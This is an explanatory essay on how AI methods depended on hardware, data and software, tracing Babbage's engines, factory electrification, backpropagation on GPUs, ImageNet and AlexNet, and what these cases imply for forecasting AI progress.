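# How AI ideas have depended on hardware, data and software, and what this means for forecasting

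## Why a good idea can fail for lack of other inputs

Many of the methods behind current AI systems are decades older than the systems. Researchers published them, got modest results and often moved on. The same methods worked far better once there were faster chips, larger datasets, and programming tools that made them easy to try. These are complementary inputs, which means that an idea needs them to work and that they are worth more because the idea exists. Forecasters have to decide how much attention to give to the ideas and how much to the inputs.

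The Analytical Engine is an early example of an idea that took many decades to realise. The English mathematician Charles Babbage began designing this computer of cogs and levers in 1834. It was to have a memory separate from its processor, take instructions from punched cards, and choose its next step based on an earlier result. According to the Science Museum in London, only a trial piece existed when Babbage died in 1871. In *The Hardware Lottery* (2020), Sara Hooker attributes the failure partly to difficulty making parts precise enough. She adds that computer builders rediscovered Babbage's main concepts a century later, when they had the tools to show that the concepts worked.

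Imprecise parts are the standard explanation, and for the machines Babbage actually tried to build it looks wrong. Doron Swade (1999), in *Babbage Difference Engine #2*, a talk by the curator who led the museum's reconstruction of a Babbage machine, reported that no evidence from the period names precision as the obstacle. Machine tools of the time could repeat a part to within about one and a half thousandths of an inch. Between 1985 and 2002 the museum built Difference Engine No. 2, a calculator that Babbage had designed for printing mathematical tables. The builders used modern methods but, as the Computer History Museum's *A Modern Sequel* recounts, took care never to exceed the precision Babbage could have had. The machine works. (It is a much simpler device than the Analytical Engine, so this doesn't prove that the Analytical Engine would have run.)

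Babbage's idea did fail for lack of other inputs, but he lacked money, management and a finished design at least as much as good metalwork. Work on his first Difference Engine ended in 1833, when his toolmaker quarrelled with him over compensation for moving a workshop. The Treasury had to pay £17,500, which the Computer History Museum's *A Brief History* equates to the price of twenty-two new steam locomotives. According to a later Swade lecture in Weissberger's *Charles Babbage, 'Irascible Genius,' and the First Computer*, Babbage never made a serious attempt to build the Analytical Engine; he looked for money at home and abroad and got none. In 1878 a committee of the British Association, whose report Ptak (2019) reprints, had no doubt that such a machine would be useful, but called the existing design "not more than a theoretical possibility". The committee expected it to cost at least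 tens of thousands of pounds and thought the design might need further invention. Swade suspects that people still blame imprecise metalwork because that explanation flatters an age with better technology.

### What a learning method needs

Most current AI uses neural networks, which are programs made of many simple connected units. Training sets the strengths of these connections from examples, instead of a programmer setting them. For each example, the network makes a prediction, and a procedure compares it with the right answer and shifts each connection's strength slightly in the direction that would have made the error smaller.

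Training draws on four inputs: an algorithm, a dataset, computing power and software. The algorithm is the design of the network and the procedure that adjusts it, and is what people usually mean by "the idea". The dataset is the collection of examples. Computing power, or compute, is the arithmetic the machine can do. Researchers count it in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication of two numbers. A model's training compute is the total number of FLOP used to train it. Without the right software, a researcher has to write low-level instructions for the chip by hand.

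How much each of these inputs helps depends on the others. By a common rule of thumb, training a simple network takes about six FLOP per connection for each example, so a network with a million connections needs about six trillion FLOP to go once through a million examples. A developer who gets ten times as many examples but no more compute can't use them all without shrinking the network. If they instead get a chip ten times faster but no new examples, they can enlarge the network or repeat the old examples, but both have diminishing returns.

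### A formula for complementarity

Economists have a standard formula for how far one input can stand in for another:

$$Y = \left(\sum_i a_i X_i^{\,r}\right)^{1/r}$$

Here $Y$ is the result, $X_i$ is the amount of input $i$, and $a_i$ is the weight of that input, with the weights adding up to one. The number $r$ sets how easily the inputs replace each other. (Economists usually quote the elasticity of substitution, $\sigma = 1/(1-r)$, which carries the same information.)

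At $r = 1$ the formula is a weighted sum and the inputs are substitutes, so enough of one makes up for a lack of any other. As $r$ falls towards minus infinity, the formula approaches $Y = \min X_i$, so the scarcest input, the bottleneck, alone determines the result. This happens because a large negative power makes the terms for small inputs much larger than the terms for large ones. With inputs of 1 and 10 and $r = -4$, the terms are 1 and 0.0001, so the larger input adds almost nothing to the sum.

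Suppose the idea, the compute and the software each score 10, the data scores 1, and all four have equal weight. The table shows the result at the start, with an idea ten times better, and with ten times the data but the original idea.

| Value of r | Starting point | Idea ten times better | Ten times the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| r = 1 (substitutes) | 7.75 | 30.25 | 10 |
| r = −1 (fairly strong complements) | 3.08 | 3.31 | 10 |
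| Y = min X (scarcest input decides) | 1 | 1 | 10 |

In the bottom row, making the idea ten times better doesn't change the result, while ten times as much data multiplies it by ten. In the middle row, the better idea adds about 7%, and even an infinitely good idea could not raise the result above 3.33. In the top row, the better idea greatly improves the result, but an observer who saw only the idea could not tell which row applied.

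The example treats the idea as a separate input, but real ideas often make another input go further. If a new method learns from one example what the old method learned from ten, the effective data rises from 1 to 10, and even the bottom row rises to 10. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) cites work from 2024 arguing that most progress in algorithms makes data go further in this way, in which case data would not become a bottleneck. An idea can also replace hardware. On the blog *Computer Architecture Today*, Yazdanbakhsh and Wassenberg credit the k-d tree, a way of organising points that lets a program find near neighbours quickly, with a speed-up similar to the 30,000-fold gain they attribute to better chips between the 1980s and 2020.

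*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) applies the formula to AI research, with compute and researchers' labour as the inputs. One version measures compute by the number of experiments a firm can run at close to the scale of its largest model. That number is the firm's research compute divided by its training compute, times a factor for how well small experiments predict large ones. A better algorithm raises effective research compute and effective training compute in the same proportion, so the two gains cancel out and the number of experiments does not change.

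Researchers have not settled how strongly the inputs to AI complement one another, and some of the best-known models start from an assumed answer. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), for instance, assumes that research tasks are complements, with $\sigma$ between 0 and 1. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) gives an informal reason to think tasks are complements. A computer inverts a matrix almost instantly, but a person still has to decide which matrix is worth inverting. Jones calls steps like this decision weak links, and expects large economic gains only after machines have taken over the vast majority of them.

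### The hardware lottery

Hooker coined the term hardware lottery for cases in which an idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software rather than because it is better than its rivals. She connects it to the Anna Karenina principle, which holds that an endeavour needs many things to go right and fails if any one of them falls short, as the bottom row of the table shows. Her main example is neural networks, most of whose algorithms existed decades before the field took them seriously. She also applies the argument to programming languages and to newer network designs that run badly on current chips.

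The lottery idea combines two claims, that some losing ideas were good and that some winning ideas were not the best available. The first is fairly easy to support, because losing ideas sometimes come back and work. Supporting the second is much harder, since we would need to know how the winner's rivals would have done on hardware that nobody built. Hooker concedes that there are few data points and that the counterfactual is hard to model.

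The main reply comes from the computer scientist Rich Sutton's "bitter lesson", the claim that methods which keep improving with more compute win in the end. On this view, neural networks succeeded on merit rather than luck, because they made better use of big hardware than anything else did. Yazdanbakhsh and Wassenberg lay out this reply but doubt it, because chipmakers now design chips for the winning approach, which makes every other approach look worse than it might be. The disagreement matters less to a forecaster than it seems to, because an idea that fits the chips of the next ten years has better prospects than one that doesn't, whether the fit is luck or merit.

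### Electric motors and general-purpose technologies

Economists made a similar argument about factories well before Hooker wrote. The economic historian Paul David asked why the electric motor, a nineteenth-century invention, did so little for productivity until the 1920s. *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (David and Wright, 1999) reports that in American manufacturing, output per unit of labour and capital grew by less than 1% a year for about three decades, then by more than 5% a year between 1919 and 1929.

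Early adopters had mostly added electric motors to their existing equipment. One motor turned a shaft that drove a group of machines through belts, as a steam engine had. The large gains came when each machine got its own motor. Owners could then put up light single-storey buildings, arrange machines in the order of the work, and stop one department without stopping the rest. But this required a new factory, and replacing an old one that still worked did not pay. Power from central stations also did not become much cheaper until after 1914–1917. David and Wright warn against a purely technological explanation. Relative to prices, industrial wages after 1920 were 50 to 70% higher than ten years earlier, which they link mainly to the end of mass immigration from Europe. They see the productivity surge as the result of electrification combined with this change in the labour market.

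Factory-level records support much of this. Damron (2025), in *Gains from Factory Electrification*, found that North Carolina manufacturers that electrified between 1905 and 1926 raised their output and productivity relative to those that didn't. Many still didn't electrify. Being near a hydropower plant made a factory more likely to do so, but only within 30 km, which suggests that factories farther away lacked a grid to bring them power. Corporations electrified more readily than partnerships or sole owners, probably because they could raise the money.

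In 1995 the economists Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg generalised the case. They argued that a general-purpose technology creates opportunities that other people have to complete, and that each improvement in it makes research more productive in the industries that use it. In *A Time to Sow and a Time to Reap*, Helpman and Trajtenberg turned this into a two-phase model of growth. Output grows slowly or falls while people invest in the complementary inputs, then grows faster once enough of those inputs exist. The analogy with AI is imperfect because electric motors turned shafts well from the start and only the payoff came late, whereas some AI methods did their own tasks poorly until the inputs they needed were available.

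### Necessary, sufficient, foreseeable

Stories of this kind tend not to distinguish between the claims that an input was necessary, that it was sufficient, and that someone could have predicted what happened. Each claim needs different evidence.

A researcher can test whether an input was necessary by holding the idea fixed and varying the input. The museum's reconstruction kept precision at the level of the 1840s and the engine worked, so that engine had not needed anything finer. These tests are easier in AI than in most history, because a researcher can run an old program on a new chip or train a modern network on an old, small dataset.

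An input is sufficient if the result follows wherever the input arrives. Cheap electricity reached many American factories years before their owners rebuilt them, so it was not enough to bring about the rebuilding. A collection of success stories can't test sufficiency because it leaves out the cases in which the inputs arrived and nothing followed.

Growth in computing power can be foreseeable even when the particular chip that provides it is not. Hooker calls the chip that revived neural networks a "hardware fluke" because its makers had designed it for graphics, but she also describes the general growth of computing power as so regular that chipmakers planned around it. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) advises researchers to anticipate new hardware and write algorithms for it before it is widely available, which is sensible only if some of that hardware is predictable. A forecaster might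 well have foreseen how much computation a given amount of money would buy in 2010 without any idea which chip would provide it.

### Two ways to forecast

An idea-based forecast relies mainly on judging how good or complete a method or theory is. Babbage's son Henry made one in 1888, when he told the British Association in his paper *The Analytical Engine* that he was "well assured" somebody would one day complete such a machine. He was right about the value of general-purpose computing, but he gave no date and could not have worked one out from the design.

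An input-based forecast rests mainly on measured trends in computing power, data or tools. The forecaster estimates how much of an input some achievement requires, then extends the trend to the year when that much will be available, but the estimate of the requirement may be little better than a guess. If the inputs are strong complements, a trend in one of them gives only the earliest possible date, and the true date may be much later because something else is scarce. People believed the imprecise-parts story for a long time, which shows that they can misidentify the scarce input even with a century of hindsight.

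Input-based forecasts would gain support if old methods improved sharply on new hardware or data with little change to the methods, or if a breakthrough followed soon after an input passed a level that somebody had named in advance. The case for judging ideas instead would be stronger if inputs were plentiful for years before a new method made use of them, or if a new method gave large gains on the same chips and data. The computer scientists John McCarthy and Hans Moravec disagreed along roughly these lines about whether AI was short of ideas or of computing power. The best evidence would be dated predictions written down before the event, including those that failed, because anyone who already knows which idea won can find an input that seems to explain it.

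## Multi-layer neural networks and the graphics chip, 1986 to 2011

Backpropagation calculates how every connection in a neural network should change to make the network's error smaller. Several researchers invented it independently in the 1970s and 1980s, and a 1986 paper by David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams made it popular. In a 2012 lecture, *The ups and downs of back propagation*, Hinton recalls that the three had come up with it in 1981, dropped it because it did badly on the first problem they tried, and found in 1985 that it worked fairly well on the same problem. By the late 1990s most machine-learning researchers had given up on it. Around 2010 a nearly unchanged version began setting records on chips that Nvidia had designed for video games.

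### How backpropagation trains a network

The units of a network sit in layers. Each unit multiplies the outputs of the layer below by its own connection strengths, or weights, adds up the products, and passes the sum through a fixed curve, the activation function. For a whole layer this is

$$z_l = W_l\,a_{l-1}, \qquad a_l = f(z_l)$$

where $a_{l-1}$ lists the outputs of the layer below, the matrix $W_l$ holds the weights of layer $l$, and $f$ is the activation function.

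Training begins with random weights. Once the program has run an example forward and computed the error, it needs to know how much that error would change if each weight changed slightly. Testing the weights one at a time would take a separate run of the network for every weight, but backpropagation gets all the answers in a single backward sweep. It starts with the sensitivity of the error to the sums in the last layer, and uses the chain rule of calculus to find the sensitivities $\delta_l$ one layer further down:

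$$\delta_l = \left(W_{l+1}^{\top}\,\delta_{l+1}\right)\odot f'(z_l)$$

Here $f'$ is the slope of the activation function and $\odot$ means multiplying entry by entry. Finally, the program updates the weights with a step of size $\eta$:

$$W_l \leftarrow W_l - \eta\,\delta_l\,a_{l-1}^{\top}$$

A chain of two weights, 0.5 and 2, with no activation function turns an input of 1 into 0.5 after the first weight and 1 after the second. If the right answer is 2 and the error is half the squared difference, the error is 0.5 and its sensitivity to the output is −1. Multiplying −1 by the second weight's input, 0.5, gives the error's sensitivity to that weight, −0.5. Passing the −1 back through the second weight multiplies it by 2, giving −2. This is also the error's sensitivity to the first weight, because that weight's input was 1. With a step size of 0.1, the weights become 0.7 and 2.05, the output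 rises to 1.435, and the error falls to about 0.16.

### Why the work suits a graphics chip

The forward pass, the backward pass and the update are all matrix multiplications. Each takes one multiplication and one addition per connection, which gives the rule of thumb of six operations per connection. Programs usually handle a batch of examples together, so the lists of outputs become matrices as well.

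Each entry in the product of two matrices can be computed independently, so a chip with enough processors can compute thousands of them at once. A conventional processor (CPU) has a few fast cores that compute the entries largely in sequence, and much of its area is taken up by circuits for fetching data early and selecting the next instructions. A graphics chip (GPU) leaves out most of those circuits to make room for more arithmetic units. Raina, Madhavan and Ng (2009), in *Large-scale Deep Unsupervised Learning using Graphics Processors*, used a gaming card with 240 small processors.

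Graphics cards did arithmetic so fast that copying data to and from them could take most of the time. When Raina and colleagues multiplied two 1,000-by-1,000 matrices on a card, the job took about 20 milliseconds, and only 0.5% of that was calculation. The rest was copying. They therefore kept the weights on the card throughout training and sent examples over in large blocks. The card was 13 times as fast as a two-core CPU on their smallest network and 73 times as fast on their largest, so it helped most with networks that few people had yet tried to train.

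### The digit reader of 1989

In *Backpropagation Applied to Handwritten Zip Code Recognition* (1989), LeCun, Boser and colleagues trained a network to read handwritten digits from American envelopes. They used a convolutional network, which applies the same small learned filters across the whole picture and so has few weights to learn, in this case 9,760. The training set was 7,291 images of 16 by 16 pixels, and 23 passes through it took three days on a Sun workstation using SN, an early Lisp-based simulator. The network misread 5% of 2,007 new digits. LeCun, Boser and colleagues noted in a companion paper that both sets included ambiguous or wrongly labelled digits, so some of these errors were unavoidable.

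A larger successor became a commercial cheque reader, which American banks began using in June 1996, according to *Gradient-Based Learning Applied to Document Recognition* (LeCun, Bottou and colleagues, 1998). It read millions of cheques per day according to the paper's abstract, but per month according to the introduction. On 646 machine-printed business cheques, it read 82% correctly, misread 1% and passed the rest to a person. The previous system had read 68% correctly with the same error rate. LeCun and colleagues attribute the improvement to a bigger network, more training data and a new design that made better use of the rules for writing amounts.

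In the 1990s, multi-layer neural networks worked on small pictures. According to an article in Communications of the ACM, looking at a window of perhaps 100 pixels, instead of millions, kept the workload within reach of weak computers. The networks did badly on larger and more complex images, and many researchers moved on, according to Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise*. The work in a convolutional network grows roughly in proportion to the number of pixels, and a picture of 256 by 256 pixels has 256 times as many as LeCun's digits. Three days of training would have become about two years, even without the extra filters and examples that a harder task needs.

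LeCun's group knew about this limit at the time. They wrote in 1998 that training LeNet-5, the cheque reader's network, would have required several weeks and more data than existed in 1989, so nobody considered it then.

### Rerunning the 1989 network

In 2022 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy rebuilt the 1989 network with modern software. His experiment comes close to the test of necessity from the previous section, because he could change the computer, the methods and the data separately. The original images are lost, so he used shrunken digits from MNIST, a collection of 70,000 images that LeCun's group assembled in the 1990s.

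Training took about 90 seconds on a laptop's ordinary processor, nearly 3,000 times faster than in 1989, but the faster computer did not make the network any better. With its original design, the network misread 4.09% of test digits, close to the original 5%, though the test digits were somewhat different. Karpathy improved the network by changing other things.

| Version | Training images | Test error |
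|---|---|---|
| 1989 design | 7,291 | 4.09% |
| Modern error measure | 7,291 | 4.38% |
| Also a modern update rule | 7,291 | 3.59% |
| Also randomly shifted images | 7,291 | 2.19% |
| Also dropout and a newer activation function | 7,291 | 1.59% |
| 1989 design, more data | 50,000 | 2.74% |
| All the modern methods, more data | 50,000 | 1.25% |

Modern methods alone removed about 60% of the errors, which is strong evidence that ideas mattered in their own right. More than half of that gain came from shifting the training images by up to a pixel, which makes a small dataset behave like a larger one. Most of the rest came from dropout, which switches off random units during training so that the network can't depend too heavily on any of them.

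Both routes required more computation. The modern version needed 80 passes instead of 23, which would have stretched the three-day run of 1989 to more than ten days (Karpathy puts it at almost twelve). The run with more data made 100 passes through 50,000 images, about 30 times as much work as the original, which would have taken three months on the 1989 workstation. A researcher in 1989 who had the extra images would still have lacked the computer time. Karpathy also knew which methods to try. Someone without that knowledge would have had to search for them, with each attempt taking days, so slow computers also delayed the discovery of better methods.

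He also tried the network on an A100, a powerful data-centre GPU, where it ran more slowly than on the laptop, probably because the network is too small to use much of the chip's capacity. A GPU would have been useless to LeCun in 1989 unless he had also made the network far larger.

### CUDA and the first networks on GPUs

Researchers had put neural networks on GPUs by 2005, with modest gains. *Deep Big Simple Neural Nets Excel on Handwritten Digit Recognition* (Cireşan, Meier and colleagues, 2010) reports that until 2007 they had to express every calculation as a series of drawing operations. Nvidia removed that obstacle with CUDA, a platform announced in 2006 that let people program GPUs in a language resembling C.

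Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, intended CUDA for scientific computing, such as weather simulation and oil exploration. Understanding AI, drawing on reporting in the *New Yorker*, recounts that investors disliked the expense and that Nvidia's shares had fallen by 70% by the end of 2008, a terrible year for shares generally. Downloads of CUDA peaked in 2009 and then declined for three years. A forecaster tracking its adoption would have concluded that CUDA was fading just before it became important to AI.

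A few machine-learning groups did start using graphics chips. Raina and colleagues used them to cut the training time of a network with about 100 million weights from several weeks to around a day. The comparable published networks they listed had fewer than four million weights. They were training deep belief networks, which learn from unlabelled data one layer at a time. This procedure differs from backpropagation but relies on the same matrix multiplications.

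Hinton's group at Toronto used CUDA for speech recognition in 2009. They first trained each layer without labels and then adjusted the whole network with backpropagation. The network got 23.0% of the basic sounds wrong on a standard speech test, according to Hinton's lecture slides, *Introduction to Deep Learning & Deep Belief Nets* (2015). The best earlier result, 24.4%, had required averaging several models. Hinton told a conference of about a thousand researchers to buy Nvidia cards, then asked Nvidia for a free one, but the company refused.

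### Plain backpropagation on a gaming card

Most specialists then thought that networks with many layers needed something more than backpropagation, such as Hinton's layer-by-layer stage. Cireşan and colleagues asked whether plain backpropagation failed on such networks or just needed more training time. They trained five ordinary networks, without convolution or any layer-by-layer stage, on a desktop computer with a gaming card. On every pass, the program slightly deformed the training digits to imitate an unsteady hand, so a network rarely trained on the same image twice.

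Their best network had 12 million weights and trained for 114 hours. It misread 35 of the 10,000 MNIST test digits, or 0.35%. The best earlier methods, which were more complicated, had error rates of 0.39% and 0.40%, but a difference of four or five digits is weak evidence of improvement. The comparison with similar networks is stronger evidence, because in 1998 the lowest error rate LeCun's group achieved with fully connected networks of two hidden layers was 2.45%, even with distorted training images. In 2011, Cireşan, Meier and colleagues combined several networks like the 12-million-weight one in *Handwritten Digit Recognition with a Committee of Deep Neural Nets on GPUs* and reached 0.31%.

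They concluded that progress in hardware may matter more than progress in algorithms and software. But they also cited a 2003 result from a team led by Patrice Simard, which had reached 0.70% error on ordinary processors with a single hidden layer of 800 units and the same kind of hand-wobble deformation. Much of the drop in error from 2.45% to 0.35% therefore came before GPUs, with the help of a new way to make more training data from existing examples.

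The GPU ran the main training steps 40 times faster than the CPU, so the best network would have taken about half a year to train without it. Cireşan and colleagues estimate that computing power per euro had been growing 100- to 1,000-fold per decade. At that rate, a 40-fold increase takes five to eight years. On these figures, the result was possible without the GPU, but the GPU brought it forward by years. The wait without it would probably have been longer in practice, because single processor cores had almost stopped getting faster by then.

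### The "cat" network

Google instead got more computing power by using many machines at once. For *Building high-level features using large scale unsupervised learning* (2011), a team led by Quoc Le trained a very large network on unlabelled frames from YouTube for three days, using 1,000 machines with a total of 16,000 processor cores. The team suspected that other researchers' networks had failed to learn high-level features, such as a face detector, because the researchers had shrunk their networks and datasets to save time. In the team's network, some units came to respond to faces and others to cats.

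Coates, Huval and colleagues (2013), in *Deep learning with COTS HPC systems*, repeated the result in a couple of days on three servers with four GPUs each, twelve in all. The best unit in their network of 1.8 billion weights distinguished faces from other images with 88% accuracy, where guessing would score 65%. Their first GPU code ran at less than a third of the chip's potential speed, so they changed the network to have groups of units take input from the same patch of the image. The work then became ordinary dense matrix multiplication, which ran faster. This is a small example of the pattern Hooker describes, in which researchers change an idea to suit the chip.

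Coates and colleagues then trained a network six times larger, with 11 billion weights, on the same images. Accuracy fell to 86.5% for faces and from 73% to 69% for cats, and they suggested that networks of this size might need new algorithms. More hardware was not enough to improve the results here, even with an idea that had just worked.

### What changed besides the hardware

In his slides, Hinton gives four reasons why backpropagation disappointed people after 1986. Labelled datasets were thousands of times too small, and computers were millions of times too slow. The other two reasons concerned ideas, as researchers had chosen the starting weights badly and used the wrong activation function.

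Backpropagation multiplies the error signal at every layer by the slope of the activation function. The S-shaped logistic curve, the usual choice in 1986, has a slope of at most 0.25, so after ten layers the signal may be a million times weaker and the early layers barely learn. Starting weights that are too small weaken it further. The rectified linear unit, which became popular around 2011, outputs zero for a negative sum and the sum itself otherwise, so its slope is one whenever the sum is positive.

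Cireşan's networks are the best evidence against this, because they did not use the new methods. They used a scaled S-shaped activation function that LeCun's group had used in the 1990s, and starting weights drawn at random from a small fixed range. LeCun's group was already adjusting starting weights to the number of inputs in 1998. When Karpathy changed only the activation function in the 1989 network, the error rate hardly changed.

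That reply holds for digits and networks of moderate depth. Cireşan's deepest network, with nine hidden layers, had a higher error rate than one with five (0.44% against 0.35%), though it also had fewer weights. AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition network, used both rectified linear units and dropout, so the evidence from digits doesn't show that hardware alone would have been enough for photographs.

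The layer-by-layer training stage was the most celebrated new idea of the period, but Hinton concedes in his slides that deep networks can train without it. It helps mainly when labelled data are scarce relative to the size of the network. In retrospect, it looks like a partial substitute for inputs, such as labelled data, that were not yet available.

### What a forecaster could have seen in 1995 and 2009

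Hinton's lecture describes two bets made in 1995. Larry Jackel, who headed a research group at Bell Labs, bet that by 2000 there would be a theory of why big networks trained with backpropagation worked well on large datasets. Vladimir Vapnik, the leading proponent of support vector machines, bet against that, and also bet that by 2005 nobody would be using such networks. Support vector machines learn a single layer of weights on top of fixed features, and at the time they were easier to use and had much better theory. Jackel lost the first bet and Vapnik lost the second. Both had focused on theory, but in Hinton's view the real limits were computers and data.

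Comparing the methods' results would not have settled much either. In the 1998 tests on MNIST, the best support vector machine and LeNet-5 both had an error of 0.8%. LeCun and colleagues nevertheless made a good input-based forecast, though they gave no date. They predicted that the advantage of neural networks would become "more striking" as training databases grew, because the networks ran faster and needed less memory. LeNet-5's error had fallen each time they enlarged the training set, from 15,000 images to 30,000 and then to 60,000.

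To predict when neural networks would succeed, a forecaster needed to know how much computing power was missing. Hinton says in his lecture that computers in the 1990s were thousands of times too slow. With that number and the growth rate that Cireşan's group later quoted, a forecaster in 1995 would have expected success between about 2005 and 2010, which is close. But Hinton gave the number in 2012, when he knew the answer. A forecaster in 1995 could have looked up the growth rate but would have had to guess how much computing power was needed. Parallel hardware was also well known by then. The founder of Thinking Machines, which built parallel computers in the 1980s, recalls in an interview for Web of Stories that people tried neural networks on them and that the machines were "thousands of times too slow".

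By 2009, forecasting the progress of neural networks was much easier. Raina and colleagues had measured the speed-up from GPUs and wrote that they could "revolutionize" the use of deep unsupervised learning, and the Toronto speech result showed that larger networks could beat a mature rival method. A forecaster who took both seriously would have been right to expect deep networks to improve quickly, but would probably have tied the prediction to learning from unlabelled data, since both groups were working on that. The big success in 2012 came from training on labelled photographs, and in 2009 few people working on neural networks were tracking how many of those existed.

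## ImageNet and the 2012 breakthrough in image recognition

ImageNet is a collection of about 14 million photographs in nearly 22,000 categories, with labels checked by people. The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li began building it at Princeton University in 2007, without neural networks in mind. In 2012 a convolutional network from Hinton's group at Toronto, trained on part of the collection, won an annual image-recognition contest by a wide margin. The network became known as AlexNet, after its lead developer, Alex Krizhevsky. No neural network had done well in two earlier rounds of the contest, which used much the same data, so the results help to separate the contribution of the data from that of the method.

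### From 9,000 images to 14 million

While earning her doctorate, Li had built Caltech-101, a set of 9,000 images in 101 categories, and checked the images herself over a few months. Her algorithms did better with it, and other researchers adopted it as a benchmark. According to Understanding AI, which draws on Li's memoir, she then wanted to cover every kind of object people commonly encounter. The vision scientist Irving Biederman had estimated that there were roughly 30,000 such kinds.

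Li took her categories from WordNet, a database that groups English words by meaning and arranges them from general to specific, with "husky" under "working dog" and "working dog" under "dog". To find pictures, her team typed each category's synonyms into several image search engines. *ImageNet* (Deng, Dong and colleagues, 2009) reports that an engine returned at most about a thousand pictures per query. The team got more by adding words from the parent category ("whippet dog" as well as "whippet") and by translating the queries into Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and Italian. These searches produced over 10,000 candidates per category on average, but only about one result in ten showed the right thing.

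People therefore had to check the candidates. In *Where have we been?*, a 2017 talk, Li and Deng give the team's early estimate of the work, which assumed 40,000 categories, 10,000 candidates for each, three people checking every image, and a speed of two images per second:

$$\frac{40{,}000 \times 10{,}000 \times 3}{2} = 6 \times 10^{8}\ \text{seconds} \approx 19\ \text{years}$$

That is 19 years for one person working around the clock, or more than 80 years at 2,000 working hours a year. The team first tried using Princeton undergraduates. They also considered having software do part of the sorting, but a dataset made that way could be no better than the best algorithms of the time, and Li wanted one that would help people improve on them.

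The team solved this problem by hiring workers through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Between 2007 and 2010 it used 49,000 workers in 167 countries, and a job that Li had expected to take more than 18 years took about two. Workers read a definition and marked the pictures that fitted it. At least ten people voted on a first sample of images from each category, and the team used their disagreements to work out how many votes the remaining images needed. For example, images of Burmese cats might need five votes, far more than images of cats in general. Independent checkers reviewed a sample of categories and found that 99.7% of the images were correctly labelled.

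### What ImageNet itself depended on

Li's idea also needed complementary inputs. WordNet held over 145,000 words by 2007. Princeton University notes that Christiane Fellbaum, who told Li about WordNet, had spent 20 years helping to build it. The photo-sharing site Flickr had more than 3 billion photos by 2009, and Mechanical Turk was only a couple of years old when the project began. Someone with the same plan in 1997 would have had an early WordNet, but few photographs to search and no cheap way to hire thousands of people for a few minutes each.

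Even the people building ImageNet overestimated how fast it would grow. In 2009 Deng and colleagues had 3.2 million images and aimed to reach about 50 million within two years. Five years later the total was 14,197,122, according to *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014). The shortfall mattered little because the contest used only about 1.2 million of the images.

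Many colleagues thought ImageNet was a mistake. A mentor told Fei-Fei Li in 2007, "I think you've taken this idea way too far." Kai Li, a Princeton expert in distributed systems, championed the project when few others did, according to Princeton University's *In the hallways of Princeton, a fascination with the human mind*. When the team presented ImageNet in 2009, the leading computer-vision conference accepted it as a poster rather than a talk. Some doubters argued that the algorithms of the day would gain little from so many images, and they were right about the algorithms most of them were using.

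### The contest from 2010 to 2012

From 2010, Li's group ran a yearly contest with 1,000 categories. Every team trained its program on the same labelled images, then ran it on new images whose labels the organisers withheld. A program could make five guesses per image, and its top-5 error was the share of images for which all five were wrong.

| Year | Winning method | Winner's top-5 error | Runner-up's top-5 error |
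|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | Support vector machine | 28.2% | 33.6% |
| 2011 | Support vector machine | 25.8% | 31.0% |
| 2012 | Convolutional network | 15.3% | 26.2% |

The winning teams of 2010 and 2011 had hand-designed the features their programs measured, such as patterns of edges and texture. After the 2011 contest, Li wondered whether the critics had been right. The Toronto entry in 2012 learned its features from the images. It used extra ImageNet pictures from outside the contest set to reach its 15.3% error rate, but its error rate without them was still 16.4%.

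The 2012 runner-up did slightly worse than the 2011 winner, but that comparison is unreliable because the organisers had replaced 90 categories with breeds of dog, which are hard to tell apart. The 2010 test images allow a fairer comparison. The 2010 winner had an error rate of 28.2% on them, later published work reduced that to 25.7%, and the Toronto network then reduced it to 17.0%.

The large dataset was therefore not enough, and neither was adding a graphics chip. In 2011 a University of Amsterdam team trained a support vector machine on a GPU for the contest's object-locating task, and its error in naming objects was 31.0%. The method made most of the difference in 2012. If support vector machines had kept improving by 2.4 points a year, as the winners did between 2010 and 2011, they would have reached 16.4% in about 2015. One year's change is a weak basis for a trend, but it suggests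 that changing the method was worth several years of the usual progress.

By the tests set out at the start, this is evidence for judging ideas, because a different method gave a large gain on the same data. But convolutional networks were already 23 years old. The computing power was probably available by 2010 too. That year, Cireşan's group trained its best digit-recognition network for 114 hours on one gaming card. AlexNet used a little over twice as many card-hours, on newer cards. The 2010 and 2011 contests lacked a team that expected a large convolutional network to work and had written code fast enough to train one.

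Few computer-vision researchers expected the 2012 result. Jitendra Malik, a prominent figure in the field and by his own account a sceptic, recalls a joke that putting "neural networks" in a paper's title lowered its chance of acceptance at a leading machine-learning conference. His colleagues considered the MNIST handwritten digits a toy problem. Malik told Hinton that only results on the real-world datasets the field used would persuade them, and he likes to think that the conversation helped to inspire AlexNet. On this account, ImageNet both supplied the training examples and provided a test whose result the sceptics would accept. In the 2013 ImageNet competition, the vast majority of the 24 teams entered convolutional networks.

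### What was new in AlexNet

AlexNet has five convolutional layers followed by three in which every unit connects to every unit in the layer below. Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton (2012), in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, report that it had 60 million weights, about a thousand times as many as LeCun's network of 1998. They trained it on 1.2 million images, passing through them roughly 90 times over five to six days on two Nvidia GTX 580 gaming cards. The basic design was LeCun's. The table gives their measurements of some of the parts they added or changed.

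| Part | Purpose | Measured effect |
|---|---|---|
| Rectified linear units | Faster training | Six times faster on a small four-layer network |
| Two GPUs instead of one | Room for more filters | Top-5 error 1.2 points lower |
| Scaling each output against its neighbours | Better results on new images | Top-5 error 1.2 points lower |
| Overlapping regions when shrinking the image | Less overfitting | Top-5 error 0.3 points lower |
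| Random changes to colour and brightness | More varied training images | Error on the first guess over 1 point lower |

A single network of this kind had a top-5 error of 18.2% and would still have won by eight points. Averaging five networks lowered the error to 16.4%, and adding two more that had first trained on the whole of ImageNet lowered it to 15.3%. The three parts with a measured effect on top-5 error account for less than three of those eight points, if their effects add up.

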